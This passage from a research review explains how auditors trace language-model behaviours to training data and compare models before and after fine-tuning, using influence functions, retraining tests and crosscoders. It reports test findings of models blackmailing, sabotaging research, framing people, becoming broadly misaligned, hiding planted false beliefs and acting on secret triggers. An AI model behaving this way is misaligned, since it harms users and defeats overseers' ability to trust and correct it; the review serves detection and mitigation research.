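K-FAC was best on all four grammatical properties, TrackStar was best on facts, and GradSim was consistently the weakest. The comparison with keyword search is less favourable to influence functions than it looks. For facts, subtracting the score of the wrong answer cancels out most of the word matches that keyword search relies on, and BM25 improved substantially when the researchers ranked sentences by the correct answer alone. An auditor often has the model's output but no matching wrong version, and influence functions did not work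 well without one for reflexives and for words such as "anymore".

A sentence that lacks the property can still help cause the behaviour. Many of the other high-ranking sentences were closely related to the property, such as "The boy hurt his knee" for the reflexive pronoun. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy fell more when they removed the most influential of these related sentences than when they removed random ones. A low percentage in the table may therefore mean that the model learned from a wider range of evidence than the researchers expected.

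The results for facts are harder to interpret. In K-FAC's top ten for the Wikipedia model, 66% of sentences mentioned only one of the two names and 19% mentioned both. Only sentences with both names counted as successes, but the researchers had also removed many sentences with one name, so some of the sentences counted as failures were probably among the true causes. Other failures were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Scaling all gradients to the same length gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

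The facts may also have depended less on the removed sentences than was assumed in the test. The reduced Wikipedia model lost 261 facts, but its accuracy fell by only 3.2 points, or about 100 of the 3,221 facts tested, so it apparently gained well over 100 others. The researchers suggest that removing sentences about Warsaw made the model less likely to give Warsaw instead of Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. But they trained each model with only one seed, so retraining noise could account for some of the gains and losses.

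### Influence that changes during training

Sindlinger and colleagues calculated influence at the end of training, but the same example can help at one stage of training and harm at another. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, show this with a small network that learns the features of animals and plants. The network learns to tell animals from plants before it learns to tell mammals from birds. At first, a training example of a dog helps it learn about sparrows, because both are animals. Once the network starts to separate mammals from birds, the dog example makes its predictions about sparrows worse.

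Retraining without the dog example confirmed the pattern. The researchers also removed examples for only short periods of training, which had the largest effect when the examples' influence was at its peak. A single score for the dog example would not show how its influence changed during training.

Their method doesn't need the Hessian. It samples many slightly altered versions of the model and checks whether those that do better on one example also do better on another. The researchers had predicted the peaks from singular learning theory. Suppose that an idealised learner is switching between two solutions and gives the new one a probability of p. The switch adds an extra term to the influence between examples i and j:

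**p × (1 − p) × (difference in loss on i) × (difference in loss on j)**

Each difference is one solution's loss minus the other's. The first part, p × (1 − p), is 0.25 halfway through the transition, when p is 0.5, but only about 0.05 when p is 0.95, so influence peaks during the transition. The peak is highest for the examples whose losses differ most between the two solutions.

Lee and colleagues found similar changes in Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints from throughout training. Very early in training, learning from opening brackets helped the model learn closing brackets, and vice versa, but each began to hinder the other as the model learned to tell them apart. Passages with repeated sequences influenced one another more and more until about 30,000 steps, and less after that. A separate small model learned to continue repeated sequences much faster when they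 were given more weight just as it began to learn this than when they were given more weight earlier.

Methods that add up an example's effects over a training run can hide such changes. If an example improves a prediction by 5 points early in training and worsens it by 5 points later, its total is zero. Zero may correctly estimate the effect of removing the example from the whole run, but a developer who moves the example from pretraining to mid-training could see a large effect that the total doesn't reflect.

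### Disagreement between methods

The choice of method can matter as much as the data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) applied 12 methods to seven models, each fine-tuned on five datasets. The methods used gradients, the model's activations, embeddings from a separate model, or overlapping words. For each combination of model and dataset, they scored the same 1,000 training documents.

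Methods of the same type agreed moderately well at best, and methods of different types agreed very little. This pattern was similar across models and datasets. Even among gradient methods, rankings adjusted for the Hessian had almost no correlation with rankings from plain gradient similarity.

The researchers also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods were of the same type. The test is generous because it fits a new formula for each query. That formula can reverse the order, so two methods with exactly opposite rankings would count as agreeing.

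Schoenegger and Roth looked at the top-ranked documents to see why the methods differed. Keyword methods often matched phrases from the templates used to write the prompts. Methods based on gradients, activations and embeddings sometimes grouped refusals of unsafe requests with answers about the model's knowledge cut-off date, which involve similar behaviour despite having different topics. They had no retraining results to show which method was right. They warn that someone could choose whichever method supports the conclusion they want, so an auditor should name the method before seeing any scores.

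### Attributing a trait

An auditor usually cares about a general trait, such as malice, rather than one sentence that expresses it, but the gradient of a single answer reflects everything in that answer. In an example from *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), a fine-tuned model recommends a black-market weapon to a user who wants revenge, and also mentions identity checks and free-speech laws. Ordinary influence functions traced this answer to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food.

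Concept Influence replaces the gradient of the answer's loss with the gradient of the model's activation along a direction for the trait, such as a persona vector:

**influence on the trait = gradient of the trait's activation · H⁻¹ · gradient of the training example**

For the same answer, this version found examples about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. Most of these examples came from the deliberately harmful half of the data.

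Because one case is weak evidence, Kowal and colleagues also removed the examples that Concept Influence scored highest from four datasets that cause emergent misalignment, then retrained the models. This reduced the misbehaviour more than removing the examples that ordinary influence functions scored highest. But Concept Influence requires the auditor to name the trait and find a direction for it, so it can miss unexpected behaviour, as forecasts from persona vectors can.

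Kowal and colleagues also show that without the Hessian and the way the weights connect one text's activations to another's, the formula reduces to something close to the projection difference that Chen, Arditi and colleagues use to forecast the effects of fine-tuning. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence, but only 142 with the projection difference and 57 with a simpler version that leaves out the model's own answers.

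The shortcuts worked well when the training data resembled the behaviour, as with harmful opinions. They were unreliable for data that caused malice indirectly, such as mathematics problems with mistakes in the solutions, and the simplest version sometimes failed completely. The slower calculation is worth the extra time in cases like these, where a reader would also struggle to guess the effect.

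### Groups of examples

A behaviour often depends on many examples together, and adding up their separate scores can give the wrong total. In the toy model, each of the 100 forum posts has a score of 0.0281, so the formula predicts that removing all of them will raise the loss on the legal answer by 2.81. The actual rise is 4.88, so the prediction is 42% too low, although the formula is almost exact for a single post. Without the posts, *w* moves to 8, but the formula predicts 7.63. The loss also rises more steeply the further *w* moves from 4.

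The error can be much larger when examples can replace one another. In the dialogue example, two collections of conversations each teach a model to hide fees. Their separate scores add up to 4 points, but leaving out both collections lowers the rate of hiding fees by 50 points.

A datamodel does better here because it is also fitted to runs in which the other collection was missing. When fitted to all four combinations, it gives each collection 25 points, the same as the Shapley value. The total is then correct, but the prediction for removing only one collection is still wrong, because no pair of fixed scores can get both right.

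Attribution could instead be done for groups of examples, such as all those from one source or on one topic. If one group contained both collections, leaving it out would give the correct answer. Grouping also leaves far fewer interactions to measure, since a million examples form about 500 billion pairs. But the result depends on how the examples are grouped, and the method would still miss the effect if the two collections were in different groups.

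Kowal and colleagues grouped training examples by the features a sparse autoencoder found in them, which made it much easier to see what the influential data had in common. But a group's score was still the sum of its examples' scores, so it could be wrong in the same way as the totals above.

### Effects on the range of outcomes

Scores for groups can still hide differences between training runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues suggest three ways to compare the distribution of possible models with and without an example: the change in average, the change in variance, and the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the results would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

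Suppose that ten models trained with an example each deceive users 5% of the time. Without the example, nine models never deceive users and one does so 50% of the time. The average is 5% in both cases, so an ordinary influence score would be zero. The Wasserstein distance is the square root of the average squared gap between the two sets of results, after each set is sorted and the results are paired in order. Here it is 15 percentage points. A developer who plans to train only one model would want to know that removing the example creates a one-in-ten chance of a seriously deceptive system.

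Mlodozeniec and colleagues estimate such effects by training several models on the full dataset, then using unrolled differentiation to calculate how each would have turned out without the example. For a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, the estimated range of results was closer to that of actual retraining than the original models' range was. The method starts with several complete training runs, so it would take a lot of compute for a large model.

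## Removing or adding data and training again

Attribution scores are estimates. To check one, researchers change the data, train the model again and see whether its behaviour changes. The usual test has four steps:

1. Score every training example for how much it seems to contribute to a behaviour.
2. Remove the highest-scoring examples, such as the top 10%.
3. Train the starting model on the rest with the same recipe, and measure the behaviour.
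4. Repeat the training after removing an equal number of examples at random, and compare the two results.

The random comparison is necessary because a smaller dataset means less training, which can weaken a behaviour whichever examples were removed. If sycophancy falls from 30% to 22% after targeted removal and to 24% after random removal, the ranking accounts for only 2 of the 8 percentage points. Sun, Conmy and Engels point out that every behaviour has a most influential example, so a ranking is not evidence by itself.

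The test takes a lot of computation. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, trained 270 models to check their rankings. This took about 5,700 hours of processor time, although each model had only 67 million weights. Variation between training runs on the same data adds to the computation, because a reliable comparison needs several models for each version of the data.

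### Filtering Olmo 3's fine-tuning data

Rosser and Lee report in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026) that this procedure mostly failed to remove traits that Olmo 3 acquires in fine-tuning, though they had expected it to work. To keep retraining affordable, they started from the 7-billion-weight version as it was after mid-training and trained low-rank adapters on about 25,000 documents, a 1% sample of the original fine-tuning data.

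They chose seven behaviours that became more common after this training:

- using bold type and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning liberal on political questions
- giving answers favourable to the Chinese government
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and steering the user elsewhere

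For each behaviour, an LLM judge scored the model's answers to 100 questions. The researchers ranked the documents in four ways. The first was EK-FAC, the second was an LLM judge that read every document, and the third was a probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise the behaviour in a model's activations. The fourth compared how fine-tuning shifted the activations on a document with how it shifted them on questions that bring out the behaviour.

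They removed the top 10% of documents in the first round and the top 25% in the second. Refusal was the only behaviour that targeted removal clearly reduced more than random removal did. The probe also seemed to work for ethical frameworks, but that model scored like the mid-trained one on every other behaviour too, so its training run had probably gone badly.

Removing the 2,500 highest-ranked documents did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less, which is especially surprising because only about 50 documents, or 0.2% of the full set, contain a phrase of this kind. The judge may have missed some of the 50, because its prompt told it to ignore a document's topic and look for indirect signs such as deference. But the model also used bold type just as often after the researchers took the more direct step of deleting the markup for it from all the training documents.

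Rosser and Lee then trained the mid-trained model on coding problems alone, and separately on reasoning and science problems alone. Each run produced a model that presented both sides and leaned liberal. The effects on bold type and validation of feelings were weaker, and refusal did not increase. When the researchers added the documents ranked highest for refusal to the coding problems, refusal returned. The removal and addition experiments therefore both show that these documents cause refusal. Deleting documents fails to remove most of the other behaviours because almost any part of the remaining data is enough to produce them.

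### The same methods on planted data

Poor rankings could also have explained the failure, so Rosser and Lee tested their methods on a behaviour with a known cause. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Each method then removed the 6,000 documents it ranked highest:

| How the documents were chosen | Share of the bad advice removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
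|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| At random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Shift in activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| LLM judge | 97% | 0% |
| By their known source | 100% | 0% |

Most of EK-FAC's apparent success comes from removing half the data. It did only 1.8 points better than random removal, about one standard error with 800 answers per model. The judge and the probe clearly worked.

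Their success did not carry over to Olmo's ordinary behaviours because the planted case was easier. All the misbehaviour came from one source, and a reader could recognise it in single documents. The researchers also removed enough documents to delete that source completely, and the remaining conversations did not cause misalignment. A coding problem, by contrast, contains nothing that a judge could recognise as presenting both sides, but training on thousands of coding problems still brings out that behaviour. The control shows that the judge and the probe can find bad advice, but not that they can find the cause of a behaviour with no separate source.

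### Taught or elicited

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations. Fine-tuning may teach these behaviours through weak signals spread over nearly all the documents, much as selected preference data can teach a model to answer in Spanish. Or the model may have learned the behaviours earlier, as part of one or more assistant personas, and fine-tuning only elicits them by making the model act as an assistant more consistently. In that case, coding problems would work as well as conversations, because any example of a helpful assistant would elicit the whole persona. To change the behaviours, a developer would have to change most of the fine-tuning data under the first explanation, and data from an earlier training stage under the second.

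The researchers favour the second explanation for most of the behaviours. Olmo's mid-training data already included Tulu 3, an earlier post-training collection that its developers reused for fine-tuning. The mid-trained model often strayed from the question, and only 14.5% of its responses were usable as an assistant's answers. When the researchers started the model's reasoning with "Okay," or counted only the usable answers, it scored closer to the fine-tuned model on all seven behaviours, and for some the gap disappeared. A gap remained for bold type, validation and refusal, the three behaviours that training on code brought out least. However, the comparison of usable answers uses only 4 to 30 answers per behaviour.

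Rosser and Lee also fine-tuned the model as it was before mid-training. It took four times as much training to act as a coherent assistant, and then showed mostly the same behaviours. They repeated the removal test for two of these behaviours, and removal worked somewhat better than in the earlier test, especially for validation. This fits the second explanation, since the model had less of an assistant persona to bring out before mid-training.

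Validation of feelings is harder to explain this way. The tests suggest that fine-tuning did teach it to the mid-trained model, but removing documents did not reduce it. A better explanation may be that the teaching was spread across many documents. A developer may therefore be unable to filter out a behaviour even after showing that fine-tuning taught it.

The small set-up limits the conclusions we can draw about full training. Even after fine-tuning, only 49% of the model's answers were usable, compared with 98% for the published Olmo 3. Some differences between retrained models may therefore reflect how well each had learned to answer questions at all. The published model also had about 100 times as much fine-tuning data, which could teach behaviours that the small sample only elicited.

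### Why informative rankings can fail the removal test

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) found that ranking examples by influence can be informative even when removing them has little effect. They trained Olmo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice and repeated each experiment 12 times with different seeds and data orders. After training on the full dataset, the model gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing 20% of the examples at random barely changed this rate, while removing the most influential 20% lowered it to 40%. Removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. These examples were also bad advice, so some harmful examples apparently dilute the effect of others.

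The drop was so small because the data was redundant. A random 5% of the examples was enough to match the misalignment from the full dataset, so a developer who removes 20% still leaves 16 times as many as were needed. Training only on selected examples produced much larger differences. The most influential tenth of the data gave a rate about 20 points higher than a random tenth did, and the least influential tenth gave a rate about 20 points lower. An auditor with a limited budget may therefore learn more about a ranking by training only on the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked examples than by removing them.

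Recognising bad data and finding the most influential data are also separate tasks. In a half-and-half mixture of good and bad advice, the safety classifier WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for EK-FAC. But removing the examples WildGuard chose did not reduce misalignment more than removing those EK-FAC chose. EK-FAC may have done better here than in Rosser and Lee's control because Paulo and colleagues scored each example by the contrast between misaligned and aligned answers, which cancels out whatever the two answers have in common.

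Removal has also worked on a full post-training dataset, for a behaviour closely related to refusal. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, ranked all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3 by how similar their gradients were to those of 43,469 unsafe answers. To save time, they used a model with 0.6 billion weights and calculated gradients only for its last four blocks of layers, which took about an hour on eight processors. They removed the top 20%, trained three other models on the rest and attacked them with harmful requests followed by a string of characters optimised to make the model comply. The table shows how often the attack succeeded, averaged over three seeds:

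| Training data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7% | 38% | 48% |
| Worst 20% removed by an LLM judge | 47.3% | 39% | 46% |
| Top 20% removed by gradient similarity | 37% | 30% | 41% |

Gradient filtering also beat random removal, and the models kept most of their other abilities. The LLM judge, the best method on Rosser and Lee's planted data, was almost useless here because Tulu 3 contains little that looks unsafe. The gradient method removed some kinds of example more often than others, including failed runs of Python code and arithmetic told as a story. Reddy and colleagues stress that they have not shown that these features cause the problem.

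But filtering may not work for every kind of misalignment. Chen and colleagues used signals from their forecaster to drop examples from UltraChat, a public collection of conversations. The retrained models usually gave fewer misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions, but in an audit using open-ended conversations, they did little better than models trained on all the data.

### Indirect evidence in grammar

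One reason removal can fail is that a model can learn a behaviour from examples that do not contain it. Grammar is useful for studying this because linguists can state what counts as a direct example. Dai and colleagues trained five models on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia and tested them on 15 points of grammar, using pairs of sentences with only one correct sentence each. For each point, they ranked the training sentences using influence functions, set aside every sentence that hand-written rules identified as a direct example, and took the 60,000 highest-ranked remaining sentences as indirect evidence.

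For instance, one test pair is "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" and the same sentence with "herself". To be direct evidence for this point, a sentence needs a relative clause between the subject and the reflexive pronoun, like "who left Victoria". A sentence in which several of ESPN's personalities "also portray themselves" has no such clause, but it was among the most influential sentences in all five models.

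The researchers removed the 60,000 sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained each model from the same initial weights with the same data order. For comparison, they removed random sentences of the same length and with similarly common words. In all 15 cases and all five models, removing the indirect evidence lowered accuracy more than removing the matched sentences. The average extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. In the five cases with enough direct examples to compare, removing 60,000 of those examples lowered accuracy less than removing the indirect evidence.

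The indirect evidence was also specific to each point of grammar. Removing the sentences for one point lowered accuracy on that point by a median of 11.4 percentage points, but on the others by only 0.3. Direct examples never made up more than about a third of the 60,000 most influential sentences, so a developer who deletes every document that displays an unwanted behaviour may leave most of the data supporting that behaviour in place.

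These rankings beat random removal, but most of the rankings for Olmo's assistant behaviours did not. The difference may be that these models learned their grammar entirely from the data being tested, with no earlier stage of training. The losses were largest for grammar that the models had barely learned. Well-learned grammar probably has more redundant support, so removing a fixed number of sentences does less harm. However, the models were tiny, and the test sentences came from templates with a limited vocabulary.

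### Traits inherited from a teacher model

Deletion can also fail when one model learns from another's answers. In June 2026, Engels and Nanda at Google DeepMind investigated the source of the date confusion and blackmail in Gemini 3 Flash. They trained the model's base version on 10,000 prompts from Olmo's fine-tuning data. Both traits persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, but largely disappeared with the original answers, which other companies' models had written, so the answers were the main cause.

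Engels and Nanda then looked for the prompts that mattered. For blackmail, they separated the 540 prompts where an answer involved role-play from the other 9,460:

| Answers to role-play prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| By Gemini | Original | High |
| Original | By Gemini | Low |
| Prompts deleted | By Gemini | High |
| Prompts deleted | Original | Low |

The second and third rows differ only in how the role-play prompts were handled. Deleting them leaves the model to apply what it learned from Gemini's other answers, while replacing the answers shows it a different way to behave in that situation. A test that only deleted the role-play examples would have wrongly suggested that they did not contribute to blackmail. Date confusion followed the same pattern with the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date.

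Subliminal learning is an unlikely explanation because the two Gemini models started from different weights. Engels and Nanda do not yet know whether the traits return because other answers contain milder versions of the same behaviour or because the rest of Gemini's answers imply the same persona.

*Open distillation of hereditary traits* (Conmy, 2026) reproduced much of this with publicly available models. Training a Nemotron model on 20,000 answers by Gemma 4 raised its rate of blackmail from 4.7% to 25.8%. Deleting the 844 role-play prompts left the rate almost unchanged, at 26.2%, but keeping them and replacing their answers with those of a better-behaved model reduced it to 8.7%. The trait did not transfer to a smaller Qwen base model, so inheritance also depends on the model being trained.

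Conmy's example of political censorship shows that inspecting the data may reveal little. The teacher, a Qwen model, often denied documented facts about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. A classifier flagged only 4 of its 20,000 answers as related to sensitive Chinese topics. A Llama model trained without those 4 still denied about 35% of the facts, up from about 1% before training. Adding 660 questions about China with honest answers reduced the rate to roughly 5%. Conmy warns that such additions may fix only the behaviour they target and leave its cause in place.

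### Adding documents about well-behaved AI

Adding data can also test whether a kind of data is sufficient to change a behaviour. In the largest experiment of this type, *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch to find out whether writing about AI influences how an AI behaves. They compared ordinary web data with three altered versions. One left out most discussion of AI. The other two added synthetic stories, articles and papers in which AI systems behave badly in one version and well in the other. These additions made up about 1% of the tokens.

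The test questions describe a situation and offer an aligned and a misaligned action. For about two-thirds of the questions, the synthetic documents described similar situations. The researchers wrote no documents for the rest. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training:

| Pretraining data | Questions with related documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
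| Ordinary web data | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI, just as replacing Gemini's answers worked better than deleting them. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained without that discussion has little to guide it in a high-stakes situation, whereas many of the added documents describe an AI that considers the harmful option and rejects it. The fall from 40% to 6% is the better evidence of generalisation, because the model had not read about those situations. But all the questions have the same two-choice format, so the result may not apply to models that carry out long tasks.

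The advantage persisted after post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary data. Unexpectedly, the model trained on bad examples was also less misaligned after post-training than the one trained on ordinary data. A forecaster who tested only the base models would have predicted the opposite. Adding good examples to pretraining did not protect models against emergent misalignment.

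Each training run took about 20,000 hours on an H100 processor, so the researchers could not repeat them with other seeds. Adding the good examples only in the last 1% of training gave a misalignment rate of 15.2% after post-training, close to the 13.2% from adding them throughout. This suggests that a developer could test such documents with less computation by adding them to the training of an existing base model. The additions lowered average performance on seven tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

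### Teaching the reasons for good behaviour

Data that resemble the test are not always the most effective addition. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's attempts to stop Claude models from blackmailing people, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime in fictional tests. They concluded that the models behaved this way mainly because their safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, while the tests had them acting on their own with tools. If so, there were no harmful fine-tuning examples to remove.

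They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured the average rate of misbehaviour:

| Added training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Situations like the test, in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of situations, with the model explaining its ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| More of these explained examples | 85 million | 1% |
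| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma themselves | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice data worked as well as 28 times as many tokens of the best test-like data, although the model only gives advice in it and never faces a temptation itself. A forecast based on how closely the training prompts resemble the test would have ranked the datasets in the wrong order. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour, where Kutasov and colleagues found that training on test-like situations had not helped. Training on test-like situations can therefore improve the test score without removing the problem the test was meant to detect, which makes the test less useful.

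The quality of the answers mattered as much as the subject. Claude wrote the advice, then rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution. Without that rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no added data. Two datasets with the same prompts and apparently acceptable answers can therefore have very different effects, so a short description of a dataset is a poor basis for predicting its effect.

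Kutasov and colleagues also trained a base model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI characters, few of which involved anything like the test. With a large, carefully built collection, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In separate experiments with a smaller Claude model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. They do not fully understand why documents work better than chats with the same content, or know whether any story about a kind AI system would work as well. They tested these methods systematically only on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, so another developer would have to repeat the retraining to know whether the same data would help.

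## Comparing a model's internals before and after training

Retraining a model to see what a dataset does requires the data and enough computing power, and an outside auditor often has neither. An auditor who can get the weights from before and after training can instead compare the two versions and look for what changed, which researchers call model diffing. The auditor doesn't have to guess the behaviour in advance, and the method can be used even when the data are secret or too large to read.

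### Subtracting activations

The simplest comparison uses the same unrelated text for both versions. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this in four steps:

1. Run both versions on 10,000 samples of web text and record the activations at the middle layer for the first five tokens.
2. Subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and average the differences at each position.
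3. Turn the average into words by inserting it into a prompt that makes the model repeat tokens, and see which tokens the model predicts.
4. Add a multiple of the average to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers ordinary requests, and read the answers.

Averaging the differences across texts removes changes specific to one text. Suppose a model has two activations, and fine-tuning changes them by (0.5, 0.2) on one text, (0.6, −0.3) on a second and (0.4, 0.1) on a third. The average change is (0.5, 0), because fine-tuning raised the first activation on all three texts, while the changes in the second cancel out.

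One of the models had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. The tokens for its average difference included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers asked the steered model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its reply mentioned a "cozy cat coffee".

In all, Minder and colleagues examined 33 fine-tuned models. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had emergent misalignment, six played a guessing game with a secret word, and one was the cat lover. GPT-5 then tried to work out what each model's training had been about, and another model graded its answer from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant that it had found the broad topic:

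| What GPT-5 had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| No activation differences, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The differences clearly help, but mostly in identifying the topic of the training data. For the misaligned models, GPT-5 could score a 2 by naming medicine as the subject, without reporting that the model had become malicious in general. An auditor may therefore learn the topic of the data without learning how the data changed the model.

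The traces probably come from overfitting. If every training document is about baking, the model can lower its loss by making baking-related text more likely whatever the input. To test this, the researchers took the direction of the average difference between the two models' activations and replaced the fine-tuned model's values along it with the original model's. This made all three models tested worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents and two of them better at predicting ordinary web text.

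### Diluting the narrow data

Real post-training data cover many subjects, so they are less likely to bias the model towards any one of them. Minder and colleagues imitated this by adding between 4,000 and 80,000 ordinary web documents to 40,000 documents containing false facts. Even the smallest addition made the traces much weaker. With equal amounts of both, GPT-5 no longer gave any model an average grade above 2.

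The false beliefs did not always fade with the traces. Dilution weakened a small Llama model's belief in the false facts, but had a much smaller effect on belief in the Qwen and Gemma models. A weak trace is therefore poor evidence that a dataset had little effect. Ordinary chat training, the broadest kind of fine-tuning the researchers examined, left few traces or none.

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West et al., 2026) recovered more from diluted data by looking at the models' outputs instead of their activations. Before a model computes probabilities, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The method runs the model before and after fine-tuning on about 1,000 ordinary texts and records the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each of the first 30 positions. The tokens recorded most often summarise the fine-tuning. For example, after training on cake recipes, a model may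 give "cake" a slightly higher score in a text about football, although the score is still far too low for the word to appear in an answer.

The researchers tested mixtures with up to two web documents for every narrow one. At every ratio, their lists contained more relevant tokens than the activation method's, and GPT-5 was better at identifying the training topic from them. So some of the trace remains when the narrow data is mixed with web documents. But the narrow data made up at least a third of each mixture, and a single dataset is usually a much smaller share of a commercial model's training data.

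Kocher and colleagues also tried a harder case, a Llama model with 70 billion weights that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models (models that score answers during training) and then to hide them. The lists contained tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. For example, "chocolate" ranked eighth, and one belief was that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate. However, the team already knew the beliefs when they matched tokens to them. An auditor who didn't know them would get a useful lead from "chocolate", but would be unlikely to guess from "math" that the model believes reward models give higher scores to answers admitting that maths can be difficult.

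The results also depend on the text used. Words for colours appeared only when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text, because the belief about colours concerned answers in Spanish. An auditor who runs both versions only on English web pages can miss such a change, so auditors still have to do some of the guessing that model diffing is supposed to avoid.

### Features that changed

An average difference is a single vector, so it blends all the changes. Sparse autoencoders can separate them into features. According to *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026), the OpenAI researchers studying emergent misalignment compared how active each feature was before and after fine-tuning, then searched about 1,000 of the features that had changed most. Of these, the "toxic persona" feature was the most effective at making the original model misaligned. *Persona Features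 Control Emergent Misalignment* adds that this feature responds to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), and most strongly to those that give the assistant a new character.

Fine-tuning can weaken features as well as strengthen them. In the four open-weight models that Vetter and colleagues compared, misaligned training suppressed features connected with safety and with the assistant's identity. A search limited to strengthened features would miss these changes.

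An autoencoder trained on the original model may have no feature for something that fine-tuning introduced. A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning one dictionary for both versions. It takes the activations of both on the same text and computes a single short list of active features. From this list it reconstructs each version's activations, using a separate vector for each feature in each version. Training makes the reconstructions as accurate as possible. Researchers then compare the lengths of a feature's two vectors:

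**fine-tuned share = length in fine-tuned model ÷ (length in fine-tuned model + length in original model)**

A share of 0.5 means both versions use the feature equally, and a share close to 1 suggests the feature is new. If the lengths are 1.8 and 0.2, for instance, the share is 0.9.

### False positives and missed changes

Some features that seem new after training were already in the original model. Early crosscoders penalised every active feature in proportion to the length of its vectors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vector for refusal reduces the reconstruction error by 5 in the fine-tuned model and by 0.3 in the original, and that each vector adds a penalty of 0.5. Training will keep the first vector and shrink the second to zero. Refusal then looks like a product of fine-tuning, although the original model also represents it more weakly. The crosscoder may also learn a separate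 refusal feature for each model, so that each feature seems to exist in only one of them. For these reasons, Kassem and colleagues avoid the penalty and instead limit the number of active features directly, by keeping only the strongest ones in each batch of text.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes another precaution, which requires the fine-tuning data. Researchers take an autoencoder trained on the original model and continue training it in stages, first on the fine-tuning text with the original model, then on the original text with the fine-tuned model, and finally on the fine-tuning text with the fine-tuned model. This helps separate features that fine-tuning changed from those that merely reflect a different kind of text.

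Crosscoders can also miss real changes, especially after narrow fine-tuning. A small change that appears in few texts hardly affects the reconstruction error, so the crosscoder uses its limited number of active features for what both versions share. Kassem and colleagues reserved 80% of the dictionary for features that may differ, and added a loss that penalises errors in predicting the difference between the two versions from those features alone. They also included prompts with answers written by each version, because the effects of fine-tuning show up more in those answers than in random web text.

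They tested this crosscoder on ten narrowly fine-tuned models and accepted a feature only if strengthening or weakening it changed the behaviour as expected. It found such features in all ten models, while the best older crosscoder found them in six. The failures are missed changes, though Kassem and colleagues call them "false positives". In the model with false beliefs about baking, one feature accounted for most of the effect. When this feature was strengthened in the original model, that model agreed that professional bakers recommend an oven temperature of 450°F, which it had correctly denied before.

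The evidence on real false positives is weaker. When the researchers compared a model with an identical copy, every feature's share stayed within 0.01 of 0.5. This is an easy test because identical models produce identical activations. A better test would compare models fine-tuned on the same ordinary data with different seeds, where every difference is retraining noise. The researchers also tested the three highest-ranked features in each model. In most cases only the first had a systematic effect on behaviour, so a feature can rank highly without such an effect.

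It is also unclear how much looking inside the model helps. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared an autoencoder-based method with a language model that describes how the two versions behave differently. The two methods performed about equally well, and the language model usually found more abstract differences.

### Describing weight differences in words

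Reading a model's answers won't reveal a behaviour that appears only after a secret trigger. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, therefore trained models to describe how fine-tuning had changed them. They fine-tuned 4,660 copies of a model, each to bring up a different topic, such as basketball, but only when the prompt began with a certain code. Then they trained a single low-rank adapter that made any of these copies correctly answer the question "What topic were you trained on?". The adapter and the question were the same for every copy, so differences in the answers had to come from what each copy had learned.

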